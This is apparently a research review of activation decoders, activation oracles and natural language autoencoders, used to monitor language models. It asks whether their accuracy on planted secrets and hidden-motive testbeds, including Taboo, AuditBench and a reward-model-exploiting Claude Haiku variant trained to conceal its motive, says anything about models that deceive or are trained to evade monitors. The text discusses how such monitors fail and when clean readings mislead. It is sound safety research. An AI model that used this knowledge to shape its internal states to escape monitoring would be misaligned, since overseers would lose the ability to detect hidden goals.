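# Can activation decoders validated on planted states be trusted on states shaped to escape monitoring?

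## Activation decoders and how they are trained

Activation decoders are language models that describe in words the internal states of another language model, called the subject model. Researchers build them because a model's written output, including any reasoning before an answer, can omit things that shaped the answer. The two main designs are activation oracles, which answer questions about an internal state, and natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which describe a state without being asked a question. Auditors already commonly run NLAs on new models before release, as Bazzani and Mossing (2026) note in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*.

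### Activations, probes and decoders

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a vector, or list of numbers, for each token. This vector is called an activation, and in Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, it has 3,584 numbers. An activation holds what the model has computed so far about the text and what may come next. Concepts tend to correspond to directions, which are patterns across many of these numbers, and a single number seldom means much alone.

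The older way to read activations is with a probe, a small classifier that detects one concept. Researchers collect activations from texts with known labels, such as true and false statements, and fit weights that separate the two groups. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) describes a probe as a freshly fitted linear decoder. The probe multiplies each number in the activation by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. A probe that flags scores above a threshold is the simplest latent-space monitor, a term for any detector that uses a model's activations rather than its text.

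A decoder returns sentences, and Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, names this readability as the reason people propose NLAs for oversight. Decoders are also attractive for their breadth, since a probe covers only the property it was fitted for. In a post on activation oracles, Anthropic hopes that they can serve as probes on demand, so that a researcher only has to write down what to look for.

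The same post illustrates a drawback of this breadth. Suppose a subject model's activations encode several facts about a user, but not the conclusion they support, that the user is Irish. A linear probe has little capacity to combine the facts, but a decoder is a whole language model and may draw the conclusion itself. Its answer would then reflect its own inference rather than the subject's state.

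*Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) also points out that the decoder's answer is plain text with no sign of certainty. This can hide information the decoder has. When detecting sycophancy, an early oracle's yes-or-no answers were right only half the time, because it tended to answer "No" whatever the question. Yet Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) report in *Building Better Activation Oracles* that the gap between its scores for "Yes" and "No" ranked a true case above a false one 83 percent of the time.

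### How an activation oracle works

*Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) sets out the standard method, which builds on the earlier LatentQA. The researchers run the subject model on a text and save its activations at one or more tokens. They then write a prompt for the oracle, which is usually a fine-tuned copy of the subject. The prompt contains the activations' layer number, one placeholder token for each saved activation, and a question, such as whether the text is positive in tone.

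The insertion happens inside the oracle. After its second layer, the researchers add the saved activation *v* to the oracle's own activation *h* at the placeholder:

$$h' = h + \lVert h\rVert\,\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}$$

The double bars stand for the length of a vector, so the formula rescales *v* to the length of *h* before adding it. Activations from different layers vary considerably in length, and rescaling removes that variation. The oracle then processes the rest of the prompt as usual and writes an answer. Training adjusts a small set of added weights to make the correct answer more probable.

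The correct answers come from three tasks:

- **Questions about a system prompt.** The subject model has an instruction, for instance to talk like a pirate. The oracle sees activations from the conversation and learns to answer questions about how the assistant behaves. A model that can read the instruction supplies the answers.
- **Classification.** Seven existing datasets, recast as yes-or-no questions, ask about properties such as sentiment or the truth of a statement.
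- **Prediction of nearby text.** The oracle receives activations from a run of 1 to 20 tokens and must produce up to 20 of the tokens just before or just after it. Any text will do and nobody has to label it, so this task can grow almost without limit.

The full training set held about a million examples. The variety of the examples mattered as well as their number. With the total fixed at 400,000, a mixture that was 60 percent text prediction did better on most measures than one made only of the other two tasks. Training an oracle for an 8-billion-parameter model took 10 hours on one high-end graphics processor. All the training activations came from the original subject model. Karvonen and colleagues then applied the oracles, without further training, to fine-tuned versions of that model, including some trained not to reveal a planted secret.

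The early oracles invented details and often answered in generalities. They could also rely on text inversion, in which a decoder reconstructs the nearby text and answers from that. Bauer and colleagues traced part of the trouble to the system-prompt questions. Many of these probably could not be answered from the activations, so training on them rewarded guessing. For their replacement dataset, they had Claude Sonnet 4.6 split a passage of the subject model's written reasoning in two and write a question about the second part. The question had to be hard to answer from the words of the first part but plausibly answerable from the first part's activations. On AObench, the group's own set of tests, this change alone raised the chance-adjusted score from 0.244 to 0.310.

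The other three changes raised the score less. Bauer and colleagues moved the text-prediction task from web pages to text the subject model had itself generated, because they thought continuing a web page mostly requires knowing the earlier text and reveals little about what the model was computing. They fed in five neighbouring layers at a little over 60 percent of the model's depth, where they expected to find more usable content. They also doubled the strength of the insertion, because a single token seldom determines a language model's whole answer. Together the four changes brought the score to 0.435. They still call the gains in capability marginal and consider it more important that the oracle is less vague and easier to use.

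The oracle in *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) receives activations from every layer of the subject model, each inserted at the matching layer of the oracle. Three-eighths of its training data consists of questions about the user, and another three-eighths trains it to predict ordinary web text.

### How a natural language autoencoder works

An autoencoder is a network that compresses an input and then rebuilds it from the compressed form. In a natural language autoencoder (NLA), the compressed form is a passage of English. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) builds one from two models with the same architecture as the subject model. The first, the verbalizer, receives a fixed prompt that asks for a description in four or five snippets, with the activation inserted where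 a word would normally enter the network. The second, the reconstructor, has only the layers up to and including the one the activation came from. It reads the description but not the original text, and a learned linear map turns its own activation at the last token into an estimate of the original activation.

The loss is the squared error between the original activation *h* and the estimate *ĥ*, averaged over many activations:

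$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat{h}\rVert^2$$

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first scale all activations to length one, so only their direction matters. They train the reconstructor by ordinary regression. They train the verbalizer by reinforcement learning, because the reconstruction error cannot be backpropagated through a choice of words. The verbalizer produces several descriptions of each activation, and descriptions with smaller reconstruction errors get higher rewards. Training then makes the better-rewarded descriptions more likely.

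That loss does not require readable English, and in some early runs the text became garbled while reconstruction scores went up. To prevent this, both models are first trained on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, which reads a truncated text and lists the features a language model would most need to predict what comes next. The verbalizer learns to produce the summary from the activation at the point where the text was cut off, and the reconstructor learns to produce that activation from the summary. During later training, a penalty keeps the verbalizer's writing close to the style of the summaries. The summaries are one model's guess at what another might be computing, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that using them introduces unknown biases.

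Bazzani and Mossing have since widened the verbalizer's input to include activations from 28 layers of Qwen3-8B and a weighted blend of activations from earlier in the text. For the last 50 training steps, they also used a judge model to reward true claims and penalise false ones, which made the checkable claims more accurate. When they applied a similar penalty from the start of training, the descriptions became vague and hedged.

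### What the reconstruction score measures

The usual measure of an NLA is the fraction of variance explained (FVE). It compares the reconstruction error with the error of a trivial system that ignores its input and always returns the average activation *h̄*:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat{h}\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar{h}\rVert^2}$$

An FVE of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means the reconstruction is no better than predicting the average. If predicting the average gives an error of 0.50 and the NLA's error is 0.15, the FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.50, or 0.70. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4 after initial training on summaries and 0.6 to 0.8 after full training.

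Šekrst and Geld (2026) stress in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that FVE compares vectors rather than claims, so a score of 0.70 does not mean that the description covers 70 percent of what the activation represents. Part of the missing 0.30 may arise because the reconstructor gives a correctly reported concept slightly the wrong strength, in which case a human reader has lost nothing. A more worrying error is an important omission that barely lowers the score. If the description omits a concept that accounts for a thousandth of the variance, FVE falls by about 0.001, whether the concept is a habit of punctuation or a plan to mislead the user.

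A verbalizer could score fairly well by only quoting the end of the text, without describing the state. Bazzani and Mossing trained a reconstructor on only the last 12 tokens of the original text, and it reached an FVE of 0.64, compared with about 0.8 for an NLA that read activations from 12 positions.

Bazzani and Mossing's training curves show that descriptions can become less useful while reconstruction improves. They tested whether the descriptions revealed the period in which a piece of prose was written, and whether they mentioned a plausible method for a mathematics problem that the subject model had answered without written working. Scores on both tests improved over the first 100 training steps and then fell, while reconstruction kept improving. They suggest that a description has limited room, so content that helps little in rebuilding the vector is replaced by content that helps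 more. Scores on other tests kept improving for most of training, so whether the decline appears depends on what an auditor is looking for.

A false statement can also have almost no effect on the reconstruction score. Denamganaï took descriptions from one released NLA and had another model alter a single claim in each, for instance changing "trademark" to "copyright". The reconstructor's estimate was about 22 degrees from the true activation before the change, and the false claim added 0.06 degrees on average. The original description gave a closer estimate than the altered one in 60.2 percent of comparisons, where guessing would give 50. It gave a closer estimate than descriptions of other conversations in all 320 comparisons. The experiment is small (35 conversations for the single-claim test) and covers only claims that can be checked against the conversation. It still shows that a description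 can identify an activation almost perfectly while containing a false claim that hardly changes the score.

More training does not reliably reduce false claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat, even though removing true claims from a description hurt reconstruction more than removing false ones, which should have discouraged invention. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) repeated the training method on three open models and found that false claims became more common as reconstruction improved.

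### The states in the training data

Oracles and NLAs both learn from activations that a model produces while processing ordinary text. Karvonen and colleagues drew half of their text-prediction data from web-style documents and half from conversations. About 95 percent of the corpus for the Claude NLAs resembled web-style documents, and the rest came from transcripts of earlier Claude models. Bauer and colleagues trained their later oracles on the subject model's own reasoning, which is closer to the setting an auditor cares about, but no one had trained the subject to disguise that reasoning.

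As a result, neither training objective rewards the correct reading of a state that was formed to be misread. An oracle is trained to match answers that someone could derive from text: an instruction, a label, the neighbouring words or the continuation of a chain of reasoning. An NLA is trained to minimise average error over its corpus, and states of a kind that never occurs there don't affect that average.

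Fraser-Taliente and colleagues argue that the verbalizer may still report honestly where the subject model would lie about itself, because the verbalizer's reward depends on encoding the activation as fully as possible. The argument has some force, since the subject's deception does not increase that reward, but it assumes that the mapping the verbalizer learned still fits the activation it is given. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) partly supports this assumption, finding that NLAs trained on an original model lose little FVE on lightly fine-tuned descendants. However, FVE is an average over whole activations, so it could stay high even if the verbalizer misread one small but important component.

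Researchers have tested decoders mainly on planted states, whose content they know because they put it there by training or prompting. The models in these tests were usually under no pressure to make their activations hard to read. States formed under deception, or under training against a monitor, may differ systematically from planted ones. If they do, a decoder's score on planted states might not predict how accurately it reads these other states.

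## Planted states and what makes a testbed cooperative

Researchers plant states because they seldom have another way to check a decoder's readings. Activations aren't labelled with their contents, and the subject model's own account of what it was computing may be mistaken or dishonest. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had this problem when they used NLAs to look for cases in which Claude recognised a test without mentioning it. They could check whether such readings became more or less common when they should, but they could not compare a single reading with the model's actual belief.

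Researchers can plant a state by writing its content into a prompt and recording activations from later in the conversation. They can also fine-tune the model, training it further on a smaller set of examples, so that the content is in its weights and need not appear in the text. They then apply a decoder to the model's activations and compare its statements with what they planted. A testbed is a set of subject models or inputs with known content.

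This answer key is incomplete because researchers know what they trained into a model but not whether a particular activation contains it. In a test called PersonaQA, Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned models on biographies of 100 invented people. The models correctly answered over 80 percent of open questions, such as which sport a person liked best, but only about 55 percent of yes-or-no questions about the same facts. Oracles for the open models read activations from a sentence that gave only the person's name. They found the right fact about 14 percent of the time, compared with 5 percent for an untrained copy. The oracles may have missed the facts, or those activations may not have contained them.

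### Secret words and risky advice

Several decoder studies use a testbed called Taboo, after the party game. Its models have learned to help a user guess a secret word, such as "gold" or "moon", by giving hints without saying the word. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) found that their Taboo models rarely said the word even under adversarial prompting. The models also won't confirm a correct guess. However, a second language model that saw only the hints guessed the word with 54.5 to 95 percent accuracy, which Cywiński and colleagues took as a sign that the hints were good and the task fairly simple.

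Karvonen and colleagues tested their oracle on 20 later Taboo models whose fine-tuning data did not contain their secret words. They demanded the word from each model, saved the activations while it deflected, and asked the oracle to name the word. The oracle was right 21 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the best earlier method that used activations. That method was based on the logit lens, which treats a middle-layer activation as if it came from the last layer to see which words it would predict.

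The 21 percent came from activations across the whole prompt, and the oracle did noticeably better when given only the activation at the token that opens the model's reply. Bauer and colleagues later reported a single-token accuracy of 46.6 percent. They also asked the oracle ten times and kept an answer only if at least eight samples agreed. This rule kept answers for 19.4 percent of the items, and 94.3 percent of those answers were correct. It reduced the oracle's recall, the share of true cases it finds, to only about 18 percent, but an auditor could have trusted most of what the oracle reported.

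Karvonen and colleagues ran two more tests of this kind. In one, the subject adapts its answers to the user's gender but denies knowing it. The oracle identified the gender correctly 97 percent of the time. In the other, the subject follows an instruction written in base64, which encodes text as a string of letters and digits, without revealing the instruction. The oracle scored 59 percent, compared with 52 percent for the best earlier activation-based method. The oracle matched or beat the best text-only attack on two of the three secret-keeping tests.

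These scores depend on choices that a real auditor could not make in the same way. Karvonen and colleagues wrote two questions for each test and kept the one that worked better on a validation set. They also note that an auditor without known answers would struggle to choose the best token to read.

The group's misalignment test used six models fine-tuned to give bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports. The oracle's input was the fine-tuned model's activations minus the original model's on the same harmless prompt, a request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist. An auditing agent, a language model that investigates on its own, used the oracle's descriptions to guess the purpose of the fine-tuning. The average grade was 2 out of 5, the same as for an earlier method that needed tuning for each task.

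A grade of 2 means the agent identified the topic, such as finance, but did not recognise that the advice was bad. Higher grades may have been unattainable because only one of the six models misbehaved much outside its topic. The test shows that an oracle can help reveal the topic of a model's fine-tuning, which is a much weaker result than detecting misalignment.

### A model with a hidden motive

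The main auditing benchmark for NLAs uses a more elaborate subject, which Samuel Marks and colleagues designed. It is a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 whose hidden motive is to do whatever it believes reward models score highly. A reward model scores a language model's answers during training, so flaws in the scoring can train the language model to behave badly.

Planting the motive took two stages. The subject first trained on synthetic documents about a fictional Oxford paper, which lists 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share, such as favoring recipes with chocolate and penalizing advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the subject to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so.

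Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave this subject to an auditing agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The agent won only if its report established that the subject knew it was exploiting documented flaws in reward models. Listing odd habits was not enough. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Anthropic's summary of the work, reports that agents without access to the subject's training data won 12 to 15 percent of the time with NLAs and less than 3 percent of the time without them, even with other interpretability tools.

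One of those tools was a sparse autoencoder, which breaks an activation down into learned features. It found features for single habits, such as chocolate in recipes, but not for the idea of reward-model bias. When the agent succeeded with an NLA, it typically asked for something like a recipe, noticed the chocolate, and then found NLA descriptions of it as a known bias of reward models.

The advantage of NLAs depended on the setup. Agents that could search only the pretraining data, which contained the documents about the fictional paper, often found those documents almost immediately, and NLAs gave these agents no benefit. NLAs also did not significantly increase the number of habits that agents found.

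The choice of layer mattered too. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read activations just before the model's midpoint, where earlier research had located a feature for reward-model bias. NLAs trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through the model described individual biases but not the general idea. An auditor looking for an unknown motive would not have known which layer to pick. Anthropic calls the exercise a toy model of misalignment and interprets the results cautiously. Even in the favourable setup, the agents failed at least 85 percent of the time.

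### What makes a testbed cooperative

A testbed is cooperative if its subjects were under no pressure to make their activations hard to read. All the subjects described so far meet this condition, including those that keep their secrets well. Training a model not to say "gold" changes which words it writes but doesn't penalize activations in which "gold" is easy to find. It may even encourage them, since a model can hardly give good hints for a word without representing it somehow. A testbed would stop being cooperative only if its subjects were trained against a reader of their activations, such as a probe or a decoder.

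Cooperative testbeds often have other properties that make planted states easier to read. One is that the content is trained in strongly and narrowly, which can mark even activations that have nothing to do with it. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, compared 33 fine-tuned models with their originals, including six Taboo models. They ran both versions on 10,000 samples of ordinary text and averaged the difference between their activations at each of the first five tokens:

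$$\bar{\delta}_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h^{\text{ft}}_{j,i} - h^{\text{base}}_{j,i}\right)$$

Here *j* is the position of the token, *N* is the number of texts, and the two activations come from the fine-tuned and the original model. This average difference often clearly indicated the content of the fine-tuning data, though it would reveal very little if fine-tuning affected only the relevant texts. For a model trained on false facts about baking cakes, the average difference translated into words such as "Culinary". When Minder and colleagues added it to that model's activations during a request for a joke, the model wrote about a method for baking cakes. They also gave such results to an auditing agent, which identified the broad aim of the fine-tuning more than twice as well as agents that could only chat with the models, and specific details over 30 times as well.

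Minder and colleagues suspect that the model overfits to the theme shared by all the examples in a narrow dataset, learning to keep it active regardless of the text. In support of this, removing the average difference made models worse on their fine-tuning data and better on unrelated text. Mixing unrelated data into the fine-tuning removed most of the trace, though it sometimes made the model learn the planted content less well.

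Karvonen and colleagues took this precaution. Ordinary chat made up 90 percent of the fine-tuning data for their Taboo and gender models and half for their bad-advice models. This makes their scores less open to the objection, but Minder and colleagues can't rule out that narrow fine-tuning causes further problems.

The subject's text can also hint at the planted content. This is most obvious in Taboo, where the subject gives hints so that a reader can guess the word. The prompts in the oracle test contained no hints, but the best readings came from the token where the reply begins, where the model may already be computing a hint. The reward-model subject's chocolate recipes were a less direct hint, but they showed the auditing agent where to apply the NLA. A hidden motive with no visible effects would not provide that starting point.

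Lastly, the decoder may have been trained on activations from a clean version of the subject model, as the oracles of Karvonen and colleagues were. This makes the test harder in one respect, because the oracle was not trained on activations from the altered model. But a light fine-tune probably leaves most of the model's representations in place, so most of what the oracle learned from the clean version still applies. If a behaviour develops gradually over a model's main training, an auditor may have no clean version similar enough to train a decoder on.

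The NLA benchmark lacks this last property. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues initialised the NLA from the misaligned model and trained it on generic text. This is how they would audit a production model, but it means the NLA inherited whatever the misaligned model had learned about the fictional paper.

### How the planting method changes the results

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) varied the planting method in *AuditBench*, a benchmark of 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Each version has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as constant flattery, invented citations about AI safety or a subtle preference for Russia's interests. Half of the models learned their behaviour from chats that demonstrate it, and the other half from 40,000 synthetic documents about fictional evaluations in which the model had shown it.

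Many of these models readily confessed when asked. Sheshadri and colleagues collected the confessions and had another model rewrite them without the revealing parts. They trained some of the models to imitate the rewritten answers and trained the rest with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which also uses the original confessions as examples of what to avoid. Both methods act on what a model writes, and neither penalises readable activations, so AuditBench is also a cooperative testbed.

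An auditing agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses per run, and a run succeeded if any of them was right. Across all tools, the average success rate was 51.3 percent on models that had learned from documents and imitated the rewritten answers, and 22.2 percent on models that had learned from demonstrations and gone through KTO.

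The usefulness of activation-based tools also varied. The table shows the average change in the agent's success rate when Sheshadri and colleagues added one of five such tools, including an activation oracle, to ordinary chat access.

| Source of the behaviour | Training against confession | Change in success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic documents | Imitation | +6.7 percentage points |
| Demonstrations | Imitation | Less than 1 point |
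| Synthetic documents | KTO | −3.5 points |
| Demonstrations | KTO | −3.8 points |

Activation oracles were among the better tools on the easier models. In the easiest version of a model with hidden scepticism about AI regulation, the agent found the behaviour in 14 of 16 runs with an oracle and 1 of 16 without. No activation-based tool helped with a model that gave Anthropic researchers only positive feedback and behaved normally with everyone else. The best results overall came from a tool that needs no activations, in which a second model writes many text openings and the model being tested completes them. It raised the agent's success rate from 35.5 to 58.0 percent.

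The drop on the harder models could have causes other than less readable activations. The scores measure how well an agent performs with a tool, and Sheshadri and colleagues saw agents ignore useful evidence or pursue misleading output. They had also refined their tools on 12 models that all had imitation training, so the tools may suit those models better.

In AuditBench, the same tools went from helpful to slightly harmful when the training recipe changed, even though no model was under pressure to evade activation decoders. A single success rate is therefore hard to rely on. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that a benchmark built on one recipe can create false confidence. They add that all their models may be easier to audit than models whose bad behaviour emerged more diffusely, because narrow fine-tuning changes a small and interpretable part of a model's representations.

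### Text inversion

A decoder can also succeed through text inversion, recovering only the words around an activation. Activation oracles are trained mostly to predict nearby text, which prepares them well for this. A correct answer may show only that the activation preserved words that an auditor with the transcript could already read.

*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* (2026) tested the released oracles for Qwen3 models on three tasks in which text inversion can't help:

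- **Arithmetic.** The oracle had to predict the subject's answer before the subject had written any of it. It gave the same handful of numbers whatever the problem.
- **Sycophancy.** The subject had changed its answer to suit a user's preference and then justified the new answer without mentioning the user. The oracle could not reliably distinguish this reasoning from reasoning without sycophancy.
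- **Missing information.** The subject was working on a logic puzzle that lacked a key fact, and the oracle could not identify what the subject was confused about.

The oracles were at or near chance on all three. They did better at explaining why a reasoning model abandons one line of thought for another. But when the researchers edited the reasoning, the results suggested that the oracles' correct answers mostly restated keywords near the activation. The oracles showed some ability on tasks closer to their training, such as detecting a slight artificial change to the subject's activations before it affected the text.

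Bauer and colleagues dispute part of this, attributing the near-chance result on sycophancy largely to the early oracles' habit of answering "No". The objection is reasonable for yes-or-no questions, but it doesn't explain the repeated numbers in arithmetic. They also found that oracles need enough activations. When asked why a model was about to change course, the original oracle scored 1.26 out of 5 with one activation and 2.10 with the last 50 tokens. The second score, though still low, was higher than Qwen3-8B's with the full text, so the oracle may have found something that a text reader missed.

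Text inversion doesn't explain most of the planted successes. The secret word in Taboo is absent from the prompt, so an oracle that reconstructed the prompt perfectly still wouldn't find it. The same holds for PersonaQA, where the prompt contains only a name, and for the bad-advice models, where the prompt asks for a joke. Text inversion might explain success on the base64 test, because the encoded instruction is in the prompt and an oracle could in principle recover and decode it. Taboo also allows a related shortcut, since oracles learn to predict the text that follows an activation, and one might predict the coming hint and guess the word from that.

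The tests therefore support only the claim that oracles can sometimes recover a planted fact missing from the text they were given. They don't show that oracles can follow a computation as it happens, which is closer to what the arithmetic and puzzle tasks required. Many questions an auditor might ask about deception are about the computation, for instance whether a model chose an answer for a reason it left out of its written reasoning.

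A decoder can also answer from its own knowledge, without using the activation. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* applied oracles to topics that Chinese models censor and found that their answers drew mainly on what they had learned in pretraining. This is less of a worry for Taboo, because the oracle learned from the original model, so its training could not have revealed which word each copy would later keep secret.

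The NLA benchmark is more exposed because the NLA began as a copy of the misaligned model, so it could perhaps have generated text about reward-model bias whatever activation it received. However, NLAs trained on a later layer did not generate the general idea, which counts against this explanation. A more direct check is to run the decoder without any activation and see which answers it still gets right. The study of Qwen3 oracles recommends making this check standard in future evaluations.

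## What a test score says about states the test did not contain

A decoder's score on a cooperative testbed is direct evidence only about states like the ones in that testbed. An auditor wants to know how well the decoder would read a model that has something to hide. A short argument suggests that the score can't settle this:

1. Researchers measure decoder accuracy mainly on planted states.
2. Those states formed without pressure to be unreadable.
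3. The same behaviour can rest on internal states that a given decoder misses.
4. Deception, or training against a monitor, would make such states more likely.

If all this is right, a decoder's measured accuracy does not guarantee any minimum accuracy on states formed under such pressure. This could be true even if decoders turned out to read deceptive models well, because it concerns only what the score supports. It also doesn't depend on whether pressure makes missed states more likely. That likelihood affects how much an auditor should worry, since states that a decoder misses would matter little if models almost never formed them.

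### What would support or break each premise

The published tests rely on planted states. Training can also require known answers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that researchers can train a supervised decoder only on data for which they can find out what the activations encode. NLAs avoid this limit in training, but their quantitative tests still use settings where the answer is known by construction. To calculate an accuracy rate for states that nobody planted, researchers would need enough independent evidence about what those states encode.

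This is especially hard for deception. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception, meaning a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in order to achieve something. A model that lies when prompted may be roleplaying. Larger and newer Google models rated most system prompts from the honesty benchmark MASK as implausible as real prompts, and Gemini 2.5 Pro often guessed that an AI safety researcher had written them. Fine-tuning doesn't remove the difficulty, because a model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may have learned a reflex, with no aim of misleading her.

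The training recipe shows what the training penalised, so it is easier to establish whether a testbed's subjects were under pressure. A testbed whose subjects had learned to evade the kind of decoder under test would be a counterexample. AuditBench's training against confession is a less clear case, because it might change activations as a side effect. Comparing the same decoder's readings before and after that training would show whether it does.

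If two models behaved alike and a decoder could read one but not the other, that pair alone would show that behaviour doesn't determine whether a decoder can read a model's states. Smith and colleagues illustrate the idea with a dog that whines to go out and then plays in the garden. It may have learned that whining opens the door, or it may be trying to make its owner believe something, and we can't tell which from the whining alone. Their extreme case is a language model that is a giant table of stored answers, some of them deceptive. Nothing about how the table stores one deceptive answer would help a detector recognise the next. Real models aren't built like this, but the example shows that similar behaviours need not share an internal feature.

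A defender of decoders could refute the premise for a given behaviour only by showing that a model can't produce that behaviour without a state the decoder recognises. Smith and colleagues describe something similar for text. The models they discuss could seldom carry out complex deception without writing out their reasoning, so a monitor that read the reasoning could catch it.

The claim about pressure is causal, so the best evidence would come from models that differ only in the pressure applied to them. Deception and training against a monitor also need separate tests, because a model's text can be false while its internal representation of the truth stays the same. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* supports this. It trained models to make systematic errors only when the word "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Linear probes, especially on middle layers, usually recovered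 the model's knowledge even when its answer was wrong, so false output alone doesn't make knowledge unreadable. But these states were also planted, and the models were under no pressure, so the result has little bearing on training against a monitor.

### A bound on the change in accuracy

Probability theory gives a limit on how much accuracy can change between two settings. Let *P* be the distribution of cases in the test and *Q* the distribution of cases an auditor will face, where a case is an activation together with its true content. The total variation distance between them is the largest difference in the probabilities they give to any one set of cases *A*:

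$$d_{\text{TV}}(P,Q) = \sup_{A}\,\lvert P(A) - Q(A)\rvert$$

The cases that the decoder gets wrong form one such set, *W*. Its error rate is *P*(*W*) in the test and *Q*(*W*) in the audit, so

$$\lvert \text{acc}_P - \text{acc}_Q\rvert = \lvert P(W) - Q(W)\rvert \le d_{\text{TV}}(P,Q)$$

Suppose a decoder is 95 percent accurate in the test. If the distance between the test and audit distributions is 0.02, its accuracy in the audit is at least 93 percent. If the distance is 0.5, the lower bound falls to 45 percent. If the two distributions don't overlap, the distance is 1 and the bound is minus 5 percent, so the test score puts no limit on how inaccurate the decoder could be in the audit.

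Tian (2024), in *Lecture 2*, derives a related bound for distributions of inputs alone, which he credits to Ben-David and colleagues. The bound has an additional term for how often the correct answer to the same input differs between the settings. For a decoder, the same activation might mean different things in a planted model and the model under audit. Representation drift, a change during training in how a model encodes a concept, could cause this.

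A decoder can still work when the distance is 1. Activations are long lists of precise numbers, so two models might almost never produce exactly the same list, and the distance could be close to 1 even if a decoder worked perfectly on both. Karvonen and colleagues trained oracles only on the original models and had some success with them on fine-tuned models, which something other than overlap in the raw numbers must explain.

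Sharper bounds therefore count only the differences that matter to the classifiers being considered. *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning* (2018) describes a measure that compares how much two classifiers disagree in each setting. Estimating it requires only unlabelled samples, which an auditor could collect. But the bound also depends on the lowest combined error that any single classifier could achieve across both settings. If that error is large, no amount of training in the first setting will produce a classifier that works in the second.

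*A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) notes that adaptation can fail for this reason even when the inputs in the two settings have the same distribution. Measuring the combined error usually takes some labelled data from the second setting. For decoders, that data would be activations with known contents from deceptive models, which Smith and colleagues find missing. Without it, any guarantee depends on an assumption about how the unseen states differ from the planted ones.

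### Average and worst case

A test score is an average-case result. It measures how often the decoder is right over one distribution of states. A worst-case claim would be that the decoder achieves some accuracy on every distribution in a broad class, including the least favourable one. Testing more planted secrets of the same kind makes the average more precise but gives almost no evidence about the worst case. If the decoder always misses one type of state, and that type was rare in the test, the misses would barely change the average but would refute a worst-case claim.

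Few practical tools would succeed in the worst case, but Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, defend that standard for research on advanced AI. They fear that a method that relies on AI systems being unable to outsmart people could stop working soon after systems reach human level, with little warning and little time to replace it. They also hope that worst-case research will be quicker, because a simple imagined case can rule out a proposal before anyone runs an experiment.

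An auditor needs something between the two, namely an average over the states that real training would produce, including any produced under pressure to be unreadable. Even a small proportion of unreadable states can greatly change how an auditor should interpret a clean reading.

### A worked example

Suppose researchers plant secrets in 100 models and a decoder finds 95 of them. The 95 percent confidence interval for its recall is about 89 to 98 percent. Suppose it also raises a false alarm for 5 percent of models with no secret, and that 10 percent of the models an auditor will examine contain a secret. This decoder would be far better at finding secrets than the oracles were at finding secret words in Taboo.

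Of 1,000 models, 100 hide something, and the decoder flags 95 of these and misses 5. It wrongly flags 45 of the 900 others and clears 855. A clean reading therefore occurs for 860 models, 5 of which hide something, so the probability of a secret after a clean reading is 5/860, or about 0.6 percent. With π for the proportion of models that hide something, *r* for recall and *f* for the false alarm rate, the general formula is

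$$P(\text{secret} \mid \text{clean}) = \frac{\pi(1-r)}{\pi(1-r) + (1-\pi)(1-f)}$$

Recall at the two ends of the confidence interval would give 1.3 percent and 0.2 percent. The interval accounts only for chance in which 100 planted secrets were sampled, not for how recall might differ on other kinds of secrets.

Now suppose the decoder still scores 95 percent on its test but flags half of the hiding models only 5 percent of the time, the same rate as for innocent models. It then misses 50 of the 100, and the probability of a secret after a clean reading rises to 50/905, or about 5.5 percent. If it flags all the hiding models at that rate, with the same test score, the probability stays at 10 percent and the reading is uninformative.

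| Hiding models read no better than chance | Overall recall | Probability of a secret after a clean reading | Probability of a secret after a flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 0.6% | 68% |
| One in ten | 86% | 1.6% | 66% |
| Half | 50% | 5.5% | 53% |
| All | 5% | 10% | 10% |

Unreadable models undermine clean readings much more than flags. If half of the hiding models are unreadable, the risk after a clean reading is over nine times what the test score implied, but a flag still raises the probability of a secret from 10 to 53 percent. This is because most correct flags come from models that the decoder can read. Unlike a clean reading, a flag also comes with a description that an auditor can investigate.

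The value of a flag depends heavily on the false alarm rate, which may also differ outside the test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues provide a real figure for comparison in their work on whether Claude recognises a test. In 50 control transcripts of ordinary coding work, the NLA readings of 2 (4 percent) suggested awareness of a test. Both were conversations about designing evaluations. With so few transcripts, the true rate could plausibly be between about 1 and 13 percent. The 68 percent in the table's first row would be 91 percent at the lowest of those rates and 45 percent at the highest.

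### Eliciting latent knowledge

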